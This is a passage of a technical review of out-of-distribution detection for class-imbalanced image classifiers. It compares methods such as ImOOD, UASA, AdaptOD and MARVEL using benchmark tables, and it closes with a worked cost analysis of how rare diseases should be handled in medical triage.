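| Textures | 76.01 | 75.92 | 81.99 |
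| House numbers | 81.82 | 78.64 | 89.20 |

COCL, which trains an outlier class and corrects for class frequency, beats outlier exposure by 7 points on the house numbers but is half a point worse on CIFAR-10. It accepts 93.9% of the CIFAR-10 outliers (FPR95), barely better than the 95% that random scores would accept.

Miao, Pang and colleagues argue that an outlier class is hard to learn when outliers are very similar to known classes. Their results on CIFAR10-LT with CIFAR-100 as the outliers fit this explanation. A plain outlier class had an AUROC of 82.0%, compared with 83.3% for outlier exposure, but adding COCL's other parts raised it to 86.6%.

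Liu, Fu and colleagues tested ImOOD, their correction for class frequency, on similar and distant outliers for CIFAR10-LT. Adding it to PASCL raised the AUROC from 84.43% to 86.61% on the similar outliers (CIFAR-100) and from 96.63% to 97.50% on the distant ones (house numbers). The gain in points was larger on CIFAR-100, where PASCL had more room to improve, but ImOOD removed a larger share of PASCL's ranking errors on the house numbers (26%, compared with 14% on CIFAR-100).

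### Misleading backgrounds

An outlier can also resemble a known class only in its background. This is easy to test with the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A classifier can then do well in training by using the background instead of the bird. The test outliers are landscapes without birds. If the classifier has learned to associate water with waterbirds, it will confidently classify an empty lake as a waterbird.

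Liu, Fu and colleagues used Waterbirds as an imbalanced training set, with landscapes from Places as the outliers. ImOOD raised PASCL's AUROC from 79.00% to 83.27%, twice the gain it produced on CIFAR-100.

It is unclear why ImOOD helps here, because nothing in it distinguishes a bird from its background. In the standard version of Waterbirds, about 77% of the training images show landbirds. With fixed class-conditional distributions, the correction factor $\beta$ is then 0.65 when the classifier is certain that an image shows a landbird and 2.2 when it is certain that an image shows a waterbird. The correction would make an empty forest that the classifier takes for a landbird look less familiar, as it should, but it would make an empty lake taken for a waterbird look more familiar. The factors that ImOOD learns could change this. Repeating the test with backgrounds unrelated to the birds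 would show whether the gain is related to backgrounds.

An imbalance ratio of about 3 is also very mild. The problem may be worse for tail classes because they have few images and so show fewer backgrounds. EAT's pasted objects could help, but its published tests use ordinary outlier sets.

### Known classes under new conditions

A classifier should usually recognise a truck at night rather than reject it. *Your Data Is Not Perfect* (Fang, Easwaran and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem of recognising known classes in new conditions, together with class imbalance and new classes. The classifier gets labelled images from one domain, such as photographs, and unlabelled images of both known and new classes from another, such as sketches. It should label the sketches of known classes correctly and reject the rest.

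Their measure, HOS, is the harmonic mean of the average per-class accuracy on known classes and the share of outliers that the system recognises. A system with 90% accuracy that recognises 10% of the outliers has an HOS of only 18%. Unlike AUROC, HOS depends on the chosen threshold and penalises wrong labels.

The method, UASA, has four parts:

- It uses the final layer's weight vector for each class as that class's prototype.
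- It pulls each unlabelled image towards a prototype or towards similar unlabelled images.
- It sets a separate rejection threshold for each predicted class, based on entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly.
- It groups the unlabelled images into clusters and makes the predictions within a cluster more alike, with more weight on confident pairs.

The thresholds could help rare classes in particular. A class whose images have a high average entropy gets a more lenient threshold. For example, if trucks have a higher average entropy than airplanes, the system accepts higher entropy in images it classifies as trucks. However, the published formula always gives a threshold of zero or less. Entropy is never negative, so the rule as printed would reject practically every image, and the working version must be different.

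The table gives the HOS on VisDA-C, a dataset with 12 classes, of which nine are known here.

| Method | Ratio 5 (%) | Ratio 10 (%) | Ratio 50 (%) | Ratio 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 20.87 | 20.16 | 22.18 | 25.32 |
| Energy | 23.52 | 23.75 | 29.43 | 32.19 |
| OVANet | 50.84 | 51.08 | 48.73 | 46.40 |
| UASA | 54.29 | 54.07 | 54.96 | 54.11 |

Imbalance has surprisingly little effect in this test. OVANet, an existing method for new domains with new classes, loses 4 points from the mildest to the strongest imbalance, but UASA stays the same and the two standard scores improve. With ten known classes, UASA loses 3 points. The differences between methods are much larger than these changes, so adapting to the new domain seems to be the main difficulty.

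Fang and colleagues intended the clustering as the remedy for imbalance. Removing it lowers the HOS by an average of 5.5 points at an imbalance ratio of 100 and 4.5 points at a ratio of 5, so most of its benefit depends little on how imbalanced the classes are.

UASA also needs many unlabelled images from the new domain, including outliers, during training. An operator can therefore use it for night scenes only after collecting night images.

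Another option is to estimate the classifier's accuracy under the new conditions before deciding whether to use it there. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that does this using the classifier's average confidence on unlabelled images. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated.

Most calibration methods apply the same adjustment to every class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues argue that this fails under imbalance, because classifiers tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Their method, MOVAL, therefore fits separate parameters for each class, such as a temperature that divides the logits, so that estimated performance matches actual performance on labelled validation images. Across several real-world classification tasks,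 it reduced the error in estimated performance by 43% compared with earlier methods.

A hospital with a new scanner could use such estimates to find out that the classifier still recognises common diseases but now misses a rare one, which a single overall accuracy would hide. But MOVAL assumes that the new images contain only known classes, so it does not replace a detector. It also needs labelled validation images of every class, which are scarce for rare diseases.

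### Adapting to outliers at test time

Auxiliary outliers may differ from those the classifier later encounters. Liu, Fu and colleagues say that unforeseen outliers limit ImOOD, and they suggest learning during deployment as a remedy. AdaptOD, from *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), learns during deployment without retraining the network.

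AdaptOD starts from the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is high for familiar images:

$$G(x) = \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

It also keeps one number $P_c$ for each class, which records how strongly outliers activate that class on average. These numbers initially come from the auxiliary outliers. During deployment, AdaptOD treats an image as an outlier if $G(x)$ is more than three standard deviations below the average for the known-class training images, and includes it in the running averages $P_c$. The detection score divides each class's contribution by the corresponding average:

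$$G^{P}(x) = \sum_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{1+P_c}$$

The table gives an invented example with two classes. In the fourth column, the averages come from outliers like the bicycle, so they are 10 for airplane and 1 for truck. In the last column, AdaptOD has also mistaken trucks for outliers, as often as it has correctly identified bicycles.

| Picture | Exponentiated logits (airplane, truck) | $G$ | $G^P$, averages from bicycles | $G^P$, averages from bicycles and trucks |
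|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 10, 1 | 11 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Truck | 1, 8 | 9 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Before correction, the bicycle looks more familiar to the classifier than the truck. Dividing by the averages over outliers fixes this, because outliers often activate the "airplane" class and seldom the "truck" class. Corrections by class frequency have a similar effect, but AdaptOD measures the bias on outliers instead of inferring it from the number of training images. The advantage disappears if trucks are included in the averages.

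Miao, Zheng and colleagues warn of this risk because tail-class images have low values of $G$ and can easily fall below the threshold. They therefore add a training loss that first divides each class's activations by their sum over the batch, then gives every known-class image in the batch the same target for its total activation.

The AUROCs below are averages over the six usual sets of outliers for CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT.

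| Training method | CIFAR10-LT, without adaptation (%) | CIFAR10-LT, with adaptation (%) | CIFAR100-LT, without adaptation (%) | CIFAR100-LT, with adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 89.76 | 91.62 | 73.52 | 75.46 |
| EnergyOE | 91.92 | 93.36 | 76.40 | 79.40 |
| COCL | 93.28 | 93.89 | 78.25 | 79.81 |
| AdaptOD's own loss | 92.77 | 94.69 | 77.92 | 81.93 |

Adaptation helps with every training method. On CIFAR100-LT it helps most with AdaptOD's own loss, as expected if that loss keeps tail-class images out of the averages. A version given the true outlier labels for the test images reached 83.6% on CIFAR100-LT, so mistakes about which images to include lower the result by less than 2 points.

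Nearly half of AdaptOD's gain over COCL on CIFAR100-LT comes from the CIFAR-10 outliers, where the AUROC rises from 62.1% to 72.8%. On the other five sets, the gain is between 1 and 4 points. The gain may be larger on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes resemble only a few of the hundred known classes, so AdaptOD could lower the scores for just those few. When CIFAR10-LT is the known set and CIFAR-100's hundred classes are the outliers, the gain is only 2.4 points. If this explanation is right, the advantage would shrink with many kinds of outliers at once. Even on CIFAR-10, AdaptOD still accepts 86% of the outliers (FPR95).

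### When a detector learns from its own mistakes

A detector that adapts to its own decisions can drift. Once it has mistaken some trucks for outliers, it gives trucks lower scores, and in many adaptive methods this causes more mistakes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats this as a self-reinforcing random process with a critical threshold. It proposes a gate that restricts what the detector may learn from, and traces this approach to 2012 work on attacks against anomaly detectors.

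AdaptOD has some protection against such a spiral. It selects images for the averages using the original sum $G$, which does not change during deployment, so a lower score for trucks does not cause it to include more of them. The selected images also all have a $G$ below the threshold, so no $P_c$ can rise above that threshold unless it started above it. Within this limit, the averages still depend on the images that arrive, so someone who sends many unfamiliar pictures that weakly resemble trucks could lower the scores of real trucks.

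The threshold may also fail. It is positive only if the standard deviation of $G$ is less than a third of its mean, and sums of exponentials often vary more than that. With a negative threshold, AdaptOD would never update its averages.

### MARVEL: medical images with rare classes

MARVEL, which Anudeep and Sundaresan published in July 2026, gives common classes, rare classes and outliers their own final layers on shared features. Anudeep and Sundaresan call these layers experts. Three of them classify images into the $K$ known classes and an outlier class. For an image of class $y$, each minimises

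$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq y} e^{\,z_c - z_y + \tau\log(\pi_c/\pi_y)}\Big)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. With $\tau = 0$, this is ordinary cross-entropy, which favours common classes. With $\tau = 1$, it is the logit-adjusted loss. With $\tau = 2$, the correction is twice as strong and favours rare classes. At an imbalance ratio of 50, an image of the rarest class must overcome a handicap of 0, 3.9 or 7.8 against the most common class. The logits come from von Mises–Fisher distributions.

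The fourth expert only separates known classes from outliers. It trains on equal numbers of medical images and everyday photographs from ImageNet. At test time, MARVEL averages the class probabilities of the first three experts to choose a label. To detect outliers, it averages the same three experts' outlier probabilities, then averages the result with the fourth expert's outlier probability.

Anudeep and Sundaresan tested MARVEL on the same three medical datasets as PASCL and PATT.

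| | Retina (RFMiD) | Skin (ISIC2019) | Tissue (NCT-CRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Training images | 846 | 6,585 | 15,555 |
| Images in the smallest class | 4 | 72 | 170 |
| MARVEL, accuracy averaged over classes (%) | 50.5 | 67.2 | 89.4 |
| Best earlier method (%) | 43.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 |

Accuracy rises with the number of images in the smallest class, although the imbalance ratio is 50 in all three datasets. The retinal diseases also look more alike, so the number of images is probably not the only cause.

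The test outliers range from new diseases to everyday photographs. The next table gives MARVEL's AUROC for each kind, with the best result among five earlier methods in brackets.

| Test outliers | Retina (%) | Skin (%) | Tissue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes left out of training | 59.9 (58.7) | 54.0 (53.4) | 69.2 (62.5) |
| Related images from another source | 99.9 (96.2) | 98.8 (94.0) | 97.1 (94.9) |
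| More distant medical images | 100.0 (100.0) | 87.0 (84.0) | 92.6 (93.1) |
| Damaged images of known classes | 95.8 (87.5) | 96.4 (91.5) | 94.8 (81.9) |
| Everyday photographs | 100.0 (100.0) | 100.0 (100.0) | 99.9 (100.0) |

The related images are wide-angle retinal photographs, smartphone pictures of skin lesions, and images of lung tissue with a different stain. The more distant ones are cross-sectional retinal scans and images of foot ulcers and cervical smears.

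MARVEL's average AUROC is 4 to 7 points higher than that of the best earlier method on each dataset. Anudeep and Sundaresan also report that it lowers FPR95 (acceptance) on the tissue images by 36.9 points compared with EAT. But the reduction is 15.6 points compared with COCL, which had a much lower FPR95 than EAT.

These averages are a poor guide to how MARVEL handles new diseases. Its FPR95, the share of outliers it wrongly accepts as known classes, is 91% for the new retinal diseases and 95% for the new skin conditions. The fourth expert was trained with everyday photographs as outliers, which may explain why MARVEL detects such photographs almost perfectly but misses most images of unfamiliar diseases.

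Some of the high scores may be undesirable. The smartphone pictures show skin cancers similar to those in the training data, yet MARVEL's score rises when it rejects them. This suits a clinic that wants predictions only on images from its dermatoscope, a magnifying skin camera, but a service meant to diagnose phone pictures would, with an AUROC of 98.8%, reject nearly all of its users' pictures.

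The fourth expert also improves classification, even though it isn't used to choose the label. Removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 9 points and AUROC by 9 to 11 points. Learning to reject outliers therefore seems to improve the shared features here, contrary to Anudeep and Sundaresan's concern that it takes capacity from rare classes.

### When should a rare class count as known?

A disease with four training images could count as a tail class or an outlier. MARVEL, PASCL and COCL treat such classes as known. Guha Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Does your dermatology classifier know what it doesn't know?*, treated rare skin conditions as outliers. According to Anudeep and Sundaresan, their training loss uses tail classes as stand-ins for unknown conditions.

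A system that counts a rare disease as a known class can diagnose it correctly. Counting the disease as an outlier rules this out, because any label the system gives is then wrong, but it may make the patient more likely to see a doctor. Which choice is better for the patient depends on how often the system makes each mistake.

Suppose 100 patients have a rare skin cancer. A wrong label delays treatment and causes 20 units of harm, a referral to a doctor causes 1 unit, and a correct label causes none. With invented error rates, the results might be as follows.

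| Policy | Correct label | Wrong label | Referred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | 40 | 30 | 30 | 630 |
| Outlier | 0 | 40 | 60 | 860 |
| Known class, but its label leads to a referral | 0 | 30 | 70 | 670 |

Counting the cancer as an outlier is worse here because the detector misses 40 of the 100 patients, but it would be the better of the first two policies if the detector missed fewer than 28. MARVEL's results on new diseases suggest that detectors are far from reliable on conditions they have never seen. Training on images of the rare condition as outliers, as Guha Roy and colleagues did, should help with that condition but may not help with others.

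The third policy is slightly worse for these patients than the first, but it protects everyone else. Suppose the system also examines 100,000 people without the cancer and wrongly labels 1% of them as having it. Then only 40 of the 1,040 people with that label, about 4%, have the disease, so a doctor should check every case. The classifier can still learn the rare disease as a separate class, which helps it find the right patients to refer.

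At these costs, acting on the label without a doctor is better than a referral only if the label is right more than 95% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, the system would have to label 59 patients in a row correctly. For a disease with four training images, a hospital is unlikely to have enough cases for this test.
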